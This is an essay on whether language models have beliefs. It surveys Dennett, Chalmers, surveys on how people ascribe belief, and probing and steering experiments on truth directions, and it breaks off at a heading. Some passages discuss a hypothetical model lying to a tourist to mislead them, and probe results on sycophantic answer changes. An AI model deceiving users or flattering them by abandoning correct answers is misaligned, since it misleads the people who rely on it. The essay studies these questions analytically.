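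Strawson also argued that a new concept can shed light on an old puzzle only if someone explains where it agrees with the old concept and where it differs. Carnap's similarity test doesn't guarantee this, since two concepts can apply to almost all the same people and still have very different implications for a machine. Anyone who defends F-belief as useful therefore has to say which inferences from ordinary belief also hold for F-belief.

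### Real patterns

We can describe any black-and-white picture by listing the colour of every dot. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) holds that the picture contains a real pattern if it has a description shorter than this list, whether or not anyone has found one. The website Geometry Matters illustrates this with six pictures of a checkerboard, each noisier than the last. Each picture takes up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. After compression, the clean checkerboard takes up 1 kilobyte, the next four take up 19, 30, 46 and 58, and the noisiest still takes up 65. The pattern fades gradually, but how much of it remains doesn't depend on the observer.

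Dennett applies the idea to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell will be off. A certain group of five cells, called a glider, moves diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be after four hundred steps without working out the state of a single cell, though they will be wrong if it runs into something on the way. In principle, people could even build a chess computer out of such shapes, and the easiest way to predict its moves would be to assume that it wanted to win.

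For Dennett, beliefs are patterns that let us predict behavior with far less calculation than a full physical description would require. Predicting a language model's answer from its weights takes billions of calculations for each token. If we instead assume that the model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, we can predict its quiz answers, travel plans and corrections with almost no calculation, though some of our predictions will be wrong. Experiments on what models say can test how accurate such predictions are.

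Dennett has an answer to the charge that anyone can make a claim true by definition. He agrees that we can define things into existence, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. That point is as real as a centre of gravity, but it is useless, whereas an engineer can use a lorry's centre of gravity to predict whether the lorry will tip over on a bend. Ascribing a belief is worthwhile if it similarly helps us make predictions, and we can't find out whether it does just by inspecting the definition.

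One objection is that how much error to tolerate depends on our purposes. Suppose a model nearly always treats Canberra as the capital of Australia but agrees with users who insist on Sydney. One researcher says the model believes Canberra is the capital and treats the exceptions as noise. Another says it has a more complicated state, a tendency to favour Canberra unless someone pushes back. Her description is longer but predicts more of the model's answers. Dennett accepts that both may have found real patterns. An engineer can accept this too, but a critic who wanted to know what the model believes may feel that the question remains unanswered.

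Many real patterns are also not beliefs, including those in the checkerboard and the weather. Dennett can reply that beliefs are the particular patterns we find by treating something as a rational agent, and that we have never meant anything else by "belief". But this is his theory of belief, so anyone who relies on it is defending reading (a), on which an undemanding account is correct. His theory also supports a different undemanding account from Fodor's, because Fodor's requires internal states as well as patterns in behaviour.

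### Openly inventing a term

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the things we talk to when we use a chatbot are "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if we can interpret its behaviour, by a suitable method, as that of something that believes this. Interpretationists propose the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether anything that meets it has beliefs.

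The term "quasi-belief" is useful to people who want to discuss a language model without settling whether it really has beliefs. Two programmers may need to work out whether a coding assistant thinks it is writing for Windows or Linux, since this affects which commands it will use. If a colleague objects that language models don't believe anything, the programmers can say "quasi-believes" instead and carry on. Quasi-beliefs can also explain behaviour much as beliefs do. If a model quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that a bus timetable would help most, we can expect it to provide one.

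In an earlier paper, *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers recommended that people who seem to disagree stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. They can also replace it with a separately labelled word for each sense. Suppose a defender says that a model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a critic says that it doesn't. Without the word "believes", they may find they agree that the model has a state with this content, uses it in reasoning, and feels nothing, in which case they disagreed only about the word. But if the critic thinks the model never uses the state in reasoning, they disagree about something researchers can test. If the defender thinks the model *feels* sure, they disagree about consciousness.

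Chalmers and Schwitzgebel both accept the triviality charge in a limited sense. If we can interpret a model as a believer, it has quasi-beliefs by definition, as Chalmers acknowledges. This doesn't undermine his view, because he doesn't conclude that the model has real beliefs or a mind. He still has to show that we can interpret models this way, which his critics can dispute. He thinks models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, though not on subjects where their answers are erratic.

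But modest inflationists can't make the charge harmless in the same way without giving up their position. Grzankowski and colleagues claim that a model with F-beliefs has something genuinely mental. If they treated "F-belief" as Chalmers treats "quasi-belief", nobody could accuse them of presenting a definition as a discovery, but they would no longer be claiming that models have mental states.

Some readers find the neutral term unsatisfying. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, although the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like a matter of degree. It also argues that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. Chalmers could reply to the first point that interpreting ELIZA this way may be unsuitable if a few simple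 rules predict its behavior just as well. The second point is correct, but it isn't an objection to his definition, which he never meant to settle whether models have actual beliefs.

A more practical worry is that people will forget what the label means. "Quasi-" often means "not really", so a reader who learns that a model quasi-believes something could easily take this to mean that the model doesn't believe it. "F-belief" misleads in the opposite direction because it sounds like a kind of belief.

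Splitting a word into labelled senses also doesn't settle much when a rule is attached to the word itself. Two lawyers may agree about everything interrogators did to a prisoner and still argue over whether it was torture, because the law bans torture. If people think a machine with beliefs deserves blame, trust or protection, they will want to know whether it has beliefs, not just in which senses it does and doesn't.

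### Whether "believe" already has an undemanding meaning

If English speakers already use "believe" for undemanding states, Fodor's conditions may describe one of the word's existing meanings rather than a stipulated one.

Schwitzgebel defends what he calls superficialism, the view that our beliefs depend only on facts near the surface. He gives the example of Trina and Jordan, who agree about plaid dungarees but differ in their internal architecture. He argues that we care what our friends believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and infer, and that we have no interest in their architecture for its own sake.

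For Schwitzgebel, though, the surface includes conscious experience. Suppose somebody always spoke and acted as though plaid dungarees were hideous, but secretly felt delight whenever they saw a pair. He thinks we would be reluctant to say that they believed plaid dungarees were hideous. He suspects people would disagree about whether a being had this belief if it behaved the same way but felt nothing at all. Even so, he doesn't strongly object to a version of superficialism based only on behaviour.

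Shevlin draws a similar distinction in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* between "deep" and "shallow" concepts. Roughly 4% of people report little or no mental imagery, yet they can still work out how an object would look if it were rotated. We say that they do this without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of imagery, so our concept of mental imagery is deep, meaning that it is partly about how people do the task. Shevlin thinks nausea is also a deep concept, because it involves particular bodily processes, but he considers belief shallow.

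Shevlin anticipates the complaint that this is mere semantics. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether computers can think is no more interesting than asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers learn nothing about air or water from this. Shevlin largely agrees, but he thinks everyday words matter to users. Someone who asks whether their AI companion understands them won't be content with a technical report on how it works.

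Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) makes the boldest argument from ordinary language. They start with plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands our question when we ask it for the capital of France. They hold that understanding and answering questions go together with knowing, believing and wanting, so they conclude that ChatGPT has a full set of mental capacities. They reject arguments that a model is "just autocomplete", because something can be autocomplete and also more than that, as Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player.

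Cappelen and Dever also deny that people are speaking loosely or pretending when they describe ChatGPT in this way. People who speak loosely usually back down when pressed. A passenger who says that the train leaves at three will admit, if it matters, that it leaves at 3:02, but people don't normally take back "ChatGPT understood my question". People who are pretending can stop or change the pretence whenever they like. Children can turn a sofa from a ship into a castle, but a user can't decide that ChatGPT answered a different question.

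We can't always tell what someone means from their words. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, argues that two people who use the same words to call a chatbot conscious may have different attitudes, ranging from pretence to delusion. People who say "it thinks I'm upset" presumably vary in the same way.

There is better evidence that scientists speak literally. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine what researchers mean when they report how confident a model is in a claim. Many of these researchers want to train honest models, and they worry that a model could learn to state sensible levels of confidence by imitating a careful person, without reporting any confidence of its own. This worry makes sense only if they think a model can have confidence of its own, so Keeling and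 Street conclude that they generally mean such reports literally. But researchers who speak literally may not be using "confident" in an undemanding sense. They might mistakenly think that the model is confident in just the way people are.

### Thin and thick belief

Some experiments bear more directly on whether "believe" has two senses. Nearly all philosophers have held that whoever knows something also believes it, but ordinary people don't always agree. In one study, participants read about Kate, who has studied hard for a history exam but panics at the last question. She correctly writes that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but thinks she is guessing. Of the participants asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, compared with 37% of those asked whether she believed it.

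Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, suggest that people use "belief" for two things. A thin belief requires only representing something as true and storing it as information. A thick belief also requires something more, such as being glad that it is true, openly endorsing it, or acting to promote it. Thin belief is close to what Fodor describes, although he requires more in terms of causes and effects.

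They tested the idea with stories from earlier research. Karen's parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and she still accepts this, but she answers "true" in a physics exam when asked whether the earth revolves around the sun. Cassie is a border collie who barks four times when asked what two plus two is. Each participant read one version of one story. Some read the original and said whether Karen or Cassie believed the answer. Others answered the same question about a version in which she also endorsed the answer, Karen by telling her friends that she can't deny the evidence and Cassie by barking the right number to help other dogs. A third group read the original but said whether "at least on some level" Karen or Cassie *thinks* that the answer is true.

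| Story | Original story, "believe" | Added endorsement, "believe" | Original story, "at least on some level, think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen (329 participants) | 11% | 61% | 66% |
| Cassie (322 participants) | 48% | 66% | 70% |

The new question also reduced the share of people who ascribed knowledge while denying belief, from 37% to 12% for Karen and from 16% to 8% for Cassie. In another experiment, Buckwalter and colleagues put both questions to the same people, and 52% said Karen thought the earth revolved around the sun on some level, while 20% said she believed it. To check that people weren't counting mere guesses as thin beliefs, they described Sloan, a slacker who picks the right answer at random in an astronomy exam. Only 28% said he thought his answer was right, even on some level.

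These results show that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. They are weaker evidence that "believe" has a thin sense, because the third group saw a different verb as well as the words "at least on some level". In a follow-up with 64 people, Buckwalter and colleagues added the same words to the question about knowledge. 80% said that Karen knew, on some level, that the earth revolves around the sun, compared with 47% of the earlier group, who were asked only whether she knew. The qualifier may therefore make people more willing to ascribe any mental state. Another possibility is that "think" is a thin word in English and "believe" a thicker one. In that case we could say that a model thinks Canberra is the capital, but to say that it believes this, we would still have to redefine "believe".

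Later work gives the general idea some support. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* reports further evidence for the distinction between thick and thin belief. *Evidence for distinct cognitive attitudes of belief in theory of mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2024) reports evidence that people distinguish more than one attitude of belief.

For language models, the bigger limitation is that Karen is a human and Cassie is a dog, so participants probably assumed that both were conscious. The earlier researchers had also used a story about a cash register, but Buckwalter and colleagues didn't ask their new question about it. So we don't know whether people would apply the thin sense to a machine.

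Surveys suggest that many people wouldn't ascribe thoughts or intentions to AI systems. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish speakers to choose between three statements about today's robots. Of these, 71% said that robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 24% said they didn't know, and less than 5% said that robots have them. When the question was about what robots could have in principle, the share who ruled out thoughts and intentions fell to 52%. In a larger study, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in capacities such as planning and acting.

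This is a problem for Grzankowski and colleagues, who start from people's readiness to say that models believe things. If people deny it when asked directly, their everyday remarks may be loose talk. But the Swedish survey was small and asked about robots, many of which talk much less than ChatGPT. Its wording also wasn't neutral. Only the negative statement specified "genuine" thoughts, so someone who thinks that robots have thoughts in a thin sense could have chosen it. The few people who chose the positive statement tended to say that it depended on what counts as thinking.

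The evidence is therefore not enough for defenders of the minimal definition. Ordinary usage probably includes something like thin belief, so Fodor's conditions have some basis in it. But no experiment has shown that people who use "believe" in this sense would apply it to things they think have no experiences.

### What follows from having minimal beliefs

Whichever of these defences we prefer, we have to be careful about what we conclude from a model's beliefs. Consider this argument:

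1. This model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia.
2. Anyone who believes this, and tells a tourist that the capital is Sydney in order to mislead them, is lying.
3. So if this model tells a tourist that the capital is Sydney in order to mislead them, it is lying.

If "believes" means "F-believes" in line 1 and has its ordinary, possibly richer meaning in line 2, the argument is invalid. We can repair it by using "F-believes" in both lines, but then we have to check whether line 2 is still true. The same check works for other conclusions that people draw from belief.

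#### Lying

Whether a false statement is a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the speaker believes. A model that F-believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so has made a mistake. If it F-believes that Canberra is the capital and writes "Sydney", it could be lying, but it could also be playing a mistaken tourist or writing the wrong options for a quiz.

Lying also requires asserting something and, on most accounts, intending to deceive. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive, because a witness can tell a bald-faced lie that nobody in court will believe. A speaker can meet Fodor's conditions for belief without asserting anything or intending to deceive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly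 have them. If they are right, a model can't assert that the capital is Sydney, so it can't lie about it, whatever it believes.

A defender of undemanding mental states can answer that intentions might have a minimal version too. A model might F-believe that Canberra is the capital, F-believe that the tourist will believe its answer, F-desire that the tourist end up in Sydney, and write "Sydney" because of all three. That looks like lying, or at least like something we have most of the same reasons to guard against. So lying requires more than minimal belief, but the extra requirements may be minimal states of other types. The evidence for such states is weaker, because Goldstein and Levinstein find it inconclusive whether models have stable dispositions to act.

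Calling someone a liar also usually implies that they deserve blame. Grzankowski and colleagues list moral agency among the more demanding mental phenomena, so having F-beliefs and F-desires doesn't show that a system is a moral agent. A travel company that discovered its chatbot had been lying to customers in this minimal sense could have good reason to take it offline without having any reason to resent it.

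#### Knowledge

If the model's F-belief that Canberra is the capital is true, does the model know it? The experiments with Karen and Cassie suggest that the belief required for knowledge may be only the thin kind. Buckwalter and colleagues argue that philosophers also mean thin belief when they say that knowledge requires belief. They quote the philosopher Richard Feldman, who explains that, in his sense of the word, people believe whatever they take to be true.

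But not every true belief is knowledge. Suppose a model learned the date of a battle from a single web page, whose author made the date up and happened to be right. The model could then F-believe the correct date, use it in reasoning and give it to anyone who asked, but it wouldn't know the date. Whether a belief amounts to knowledge depends partly on where it came from and how reliable its source was. Fodor's conditions don't mention this. The belief that Canberra is Australia's capital is a better example of knowledge, because so much of what people have written about the capital is accurate, and they wrote that it was Canberra because it is.

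Some philosophers require more than a reliable source. If a believer must be able to give reasons and see that they support the belief, a model would need to understand its own evidence, and the reasons it gives might have played no part in producing its answer. Cappelen and Dever answer the objection that ChatGPT lacks justification by arguing that it has evidence for its beliefs. Linda Zagzebski, whom Buckwalter and colleagues also quote, describes knowing as a relation between a "conscious subject" and some part of reality. On that definition, a model without experiences knows nothing, even if its F-beliefs are perfectly reliable.

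Knowledge always requires something beyond the minimal conditions for belief, but on many accounts it doesn't require a richer mind. We could establish that a model knows something by showing that its F-belief is true and that it acquired the belief reliably.

#### Interests that count morally

Something has interests if things can go well or badly for it. Many people who hear that a model has beliefs will wonder whether it also has interests that we ought to take into account. But beliefs alone don't give a model interests. A model could F-believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, that its user is in a hurry, and even that its developers will delete it tomorrow. If it doesn't want or feel anything, none of this is good or bad for it.

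Many philosophers think the missing ingredient is the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. No combination of F-beliefs guarantees this capacity, because Fodor's conditions don't include feeling. Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Their ratings don't settle whether it can feel either, but they show that people can attribute some planning and acting to AI systems without thinking that those systems feel much.

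Others hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On this theory, F-desires might be enough for wellbeing. Fodor's account covers desires as well as beliefs, and requires neither to be conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems may have wellbeing for reasons of this kind, even if they aren't conscious. Suppose a language agent has an F-desire to organise a party, and nobody comes. If frustrated desires are bad for whoever has them, and F-desires are desires in the relevant sense, this was bad for the agent.

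The inference is most likely to fail at the second "if". When we think that a frustrated desire is bad for someone, we usually imagine a person who is disappointed, or who at least felt drawn to what they wanted. It isn't clear that we would think the same about a state that only had the causal role of a desire. McCarthy ascribed a goal to his thermostat, but nobody thinks it is bad for the thermostat if the room stays cold. A language agent's desires are far more complex and connect with far more of its beliefs. But we would need an argument that this complexity can make frustration bad for the agent when there is no feeling, and defining "belief" and "desire" by Fodor's conditions can't provide one.

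## Experiments on the internal states of language models

A big enough lookup table could output that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so to ascribe beliefs to a model, representationalists need evidence from its internal states as well as its answers.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a more practical reason to look at a model's internal states. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't be paid and may have no preference for money. However, researchers can read and change any number a model computes, then run it again from the same starting point, which psychologists can't do with a person.

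Most of this research is about whether a model marks sentences as true or false while it processes them, and whether those marks affect what it writes. Less of it is about a single belief, such as the one about Canberra.

### How probes and steering work

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 4,096 of them per token at each layer. Researchers usually study the activations for the last token of a sentence, which can reflect the whole sentence.

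To train a probe, they run hundreds or thousands of sentences through the model, save the activations, and label each set "true" or "false". The probe gets the activations and the labels but never sees the sentences. The simplest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p*(true) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>4096</sub>*h*<sub>4096</sub>

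Here the *h*s are the activations and the *w*s are the weights. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

We can picture each list of activations as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The weights define a direction in that space, with true sentences towards one end and false ones towards the other. Researchers call this a truth direction.

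A successful probe shows that someone could work out from the activations whether a sentence is true, but not that the model does so. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and based entirely on his uncle's answers, but his uncle doesn't believe them or use them when buying shares.

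Steering tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers add a multiple of the truth direction to the model's activations and check whether its output changes as expected. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that normally recommends the umbrella might recommend the newspaper after researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". This would be evidence that the model relies on that state.

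*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports an experiment on whether models retract their answers. Steering a model towards treating its answer as correct made it retract less, and steering it the other way made it retract much more. When steered the second way, the model also tended to keep writing where it would otherwise have stopped, adding details that could help to check the answer, such as a person's birthplace. This is better evidence of belief than a switch from "true" to "false" in a quiz would be, because people who doubt what they have just said often check it too.

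### Two early methods that failed

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two ways of finding beliefs in LLaMA 30b, an older model, and neither worked. Later researchers tried to fix these failures.

In the first method, Azaria and Mitchell train a probe on labelled statements about several subjects, such as animals and companies, and test it on another. In Levinstein and Herrmann's version, the probes classified between 69% and 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. But almost none of the statements contained the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann changed statements like "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy on scientific facts fell from about 82% to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. New probes trained on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies still classified only 53%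 to 60% of the negated scientific facts correctly.

A classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to tell grass from sand, and will then call a cow on a beach a camel. Levinstein and Herrmann think the probes had similarly learned something that was merely correlated with truth in the training data.

The second method, contrast-consistent search, comes from Burns and colleagues and needs no labels. It uses pairs of sentences, one of which denies the other. If *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the first sentence and *q* the probability that it gives to the second, training tries to make this penalty small:

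(1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)<sup>2</sup>

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, since exactly one sentence in each pair is true. The second part penalises uncertainty. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 gets 0.0001.

A probe can also get a tiny penalty by giving 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it, and this is roughly what happened. At the model's last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, although only about half of each group was true. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. Burns and colleagues had a method for adjusting the activations to hide which sentence contained the negation, but it didn't help here.

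Levinstein and Herrmann didn't conclude that language models have no beliefs. They thought that only better experiments could settle the question.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that these experiments could use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and they think that the better it meets the criteria, the more useful it is to call the state belief-like.

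*Accuracy* requires the state to be right most of the time on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer. This excludes a direction that separates long sentences from short ones. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since someone could train a model only on falsehoods. They rejected this because they thought reasonableness was much harder to test and did less to explain why models succeed.

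High accuracy doesn't show that a probe has found a representation of truth, because researchers can only test the probe on statements whose truth nobody disputes. For these statements, being true largely coincides with being commonly believed, accepted by scientists and easy to check online. A probe that detected common belief instead would do very well until it was tested on a popular misconception, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

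*Coherence* requires the state to be consistent across sentences related by logic or meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false and a paraphrase as true. If it also marks "Proust was French" as true, it should mark "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as true. This requirement excludes the direction that only registered negations. Researchers can check coherence even where they don't know the answer. For example, the state should mark the number of stars in the Milky Way as either odd or even, but not both. But a coherent state may not track truth, since a direction for "true in the Sherlock Holmes stories" could easily pass.

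*Uniformity* requires the same state, read in the same way, to mark truth in every subject, whether the sentence is about cities or numbers. A model that used unrelated directions for different subjects would not meet this requirement, though Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it would still have beliefs in some sense. They want uniformity partly for practical reasons, since we could use a probe that works in every subject to find out what a model believes about questions that nobody has answered. Uniformity alone can't show that a state marks truth, because a state that marks what is commonly believed might also be uniform.

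*Use* requires the model to rely on the state, in the way appropriate for a belief, when it works out what to write. This excludes the nephew's forecasts. Affecting the output isn't enough, because many states that do so, such as one that registers whether a noun is plural, aren't beliefs. Use is the hardest of the four requirements to test, because what a believer does depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs about Australia, but only the honest one would tell a tourist looking for the capital to go to Canberra.

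Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time. But they say that if no state in a model meets the four criteria, calling the model a believer probably isn't helpful. So a model could fail to qualify as a believer on their account.

### Whether models meet the criteria

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) is the most direct test and applies all four criteria. The study probed the main list of activations that passes from layer to layer, as well as individual attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what models did. Coherence was moderate. When the training data were diverse, the probes found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results for attention heads were especially encouraging.

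Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. This is good evidence for the empirical half of modest inflationism, the claim that models have undemanding states. But someone who rejects those accounts can accept all the results and still deny that models have propositional attitudes.

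*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also helps to explain why the early probes failed. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four small models and scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that the probe rates every false statement above every true one. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes scored close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. By the middle layers, the probes scored well on both kinds of sentence.

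Poulis and colleagues explain this by separating two directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the other for about 10%. At layer 12 they were about equal, and in later layers the non-reversing direction accounted for more. A probe at an early layer therefore seems to measure the model's internal state before the model has processed how "not" changes the sentence's meaning.

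This supports coherence, but Poulis and colleagues also found limits to uniformity. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes were also less reliable on counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The largest model they tested had about nine billion weights, so bigger models might do better.

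In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts about fictional worlds. Their main model has 70 billion weights. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on flattery, where a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on everything at once did well on everything, including flattery.

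Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has many truth directions, some general and some specific to a subject. Fine-tuning seems to affect how these directions are arranged. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on flattery in the base version of a model and 0.62 in the chat version.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, point out that many of these studies use artificial statements, so their results may not carry over to text that a model writes itself. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to sorting all statements into "true" and "false", and use more than two categories. A model might have no view about the population of a village it has never read about, but a probe with two categories would still classify any statement about that population as true or false.

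Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that a probe's verdict on a sentence can also depend on the text before it. This can be appropriate. If a text first states that parliament has moved the capital to Perth, a believer who trusts the text should stop believing that Canberra is the capital. But if a spelling mistake also changes the verdict, the probe probably hasn't found a belief.

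### "Belief states" that nobody thinks are beliefs

An experiment on what mathematicians call a "belief state" shows what can and can't follow from a definition. A hidden Markov model is an imaginary machine with a few internal states. At each step it prints a letter and may move to another state, but an observer sees only the letters. The belief state is the set of probabilities that a perfectly rational observer would assign to the machine's internal states after reading the letters so far.

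Suppose that a machine has two states, A and B, and is equally likely to start in either. In state A it prints F 90% of the time, and in state B 30% of the time. After each letter, there is a 20% chance that it switches states. If the first letter is F, an ideal observer calculates:

1. The probability that the machine was in A when it printed F is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.
2. The machine may have switched since, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.
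3. The probability that the next letter is F is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.69.

The belief state after one letter is therefore 65% for A and 35% for B. The observer updates it in the same way after each new letter.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such machines. They designed 30 of the machines themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The models received no description of what produced the letters, but their predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

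Linear probes could then recover the belief states from the activations. R<sup>2</sup> measures how well a probe does this. It is 1 if the probe recovers the belief states perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing their average. At the best layer, R<sup>2</sup> was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the machine. The probes failed when Balcells and colleagues shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the activations.

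They also checked whether the models were just storing the probabilities of the next letter. For some machines those probabilities determine the belief state, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. But for two of the four families of machines, the activations held more information about the belief state than the next-letter probabilities could provide. When the researchers inserted a different belief state into the activations, the model's predictions shifted to fit it, while inserting a random one had no such effect. They haven't established whether the extra information affects predictions beyond the next letter.

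"Belief state" has a purely stipulated meaning here, but finding that the models have belief states was still a discovery, because they might instead have relied on a shortcut, such as using only the last letter or two. Claims based on a stipulated definition therefore need not be empty.

This result does not show whether the models have minds. A spreadsheet can carry out the three steps above, and nobody would say that it believes the machine is in state A. Balcells and colleagues conclude only that the language models come close to ideal prediction. Finding F-beliefs in a model does not show whether it has a mind either.

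The two cases aren't exactly alike, because Fodor requires more. A belief state can be inaccurate and can affect what the model writes, so it arguably meets his first two conditions. His third condition would lead us to expect it to combine with desires to produce plans, and with beliefs about things other than the machine, but it doesn't.

### Whether the four properties belong together

If natural kinds are clusters of properties, we can test whether belief-like states are a kind by taking states that meet one of the four criteria and checking whether they usually meet the rest. If they do, and something causes the properties to occur together, belief-like states may be a kind, at least within language models. If states regularly meet some criteria but not others, the criteria are a useful checklist but don't identify one kind of thing.

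The evidence so far is mixed. Mendozza and Søgaard found all four properties in the same models, though to different degrees. But Poulis and colleagues found early layers where a probe was accurate on simple statements and gave highly incoherent results on negations.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also looked for belief states in the mathematical sense. A probe could easily read them in a small model called OLMo-2-1B, but replacing the activations with others didn't change the model's predictions as it should have. The model contained the information but apparently wasn't using it in that form.

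Ying and colleagues found that a direction can meet the uniformity criterion without meeting the use criterion. They steered a model with eight billion weights while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the probability it assigned to the right answer to the probability it assigned to a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5% on average, but steering along the general direction, which works across subjects, lowered it by about 7%.

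These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues point out that the test may have been unfair to the general direction, which mixed facts with flattery when the questions were only about facts. But they also suggest that the general direction might be a blend of specific ones, and that the model might not use this blend even though a probe can read it. A doctor could write one questionnaire that detects both flu and measles, though they are different diseases. Similarly, a probe trained on many subjects may find a direction that works for all of them even if the model has no single way of marking truth. This makes Mendozza and Søgaard's result on uniformity harder to interpret, since it too depended on diverse training data.

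Uniformity matters more than the other criteria for answering the triviality objection, because accuracy, coherence and use are close to what Fodor's conditions already require. Those conditions don't require a model to mark truth in the same way for statements about cities and statements about arithmetic. If models that meet the conditions did so anyway, and used the mark, we would have learned something about F-beliefs that isn't in the definition, which is the sort of discovery Grzankowski and colleagues need.

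Even if F-beliefs share many properties across models, that wouldn't show that they belong to the same kind as ours. The models in these experiments have similar designs and learned from similar text, which could easily explain the shared properties. Petrol cars also share many properties because engineers build them in similar ways, but we can't use those properties to learn how horses pull carts.

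Truth directions also don't fully answer the worry that a neural network has no separate state for each belief, because a truth direction is the same for every sentence. A probe also detects it only while the model is processing the sentence, so Ramsey and colleagues' objection to identifying beliefs with temporary activation patterns still applies. A better test would alter only what the model has stored about Canberra and see which of its answers change.

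### Why internal evidence needs behavioural evidence

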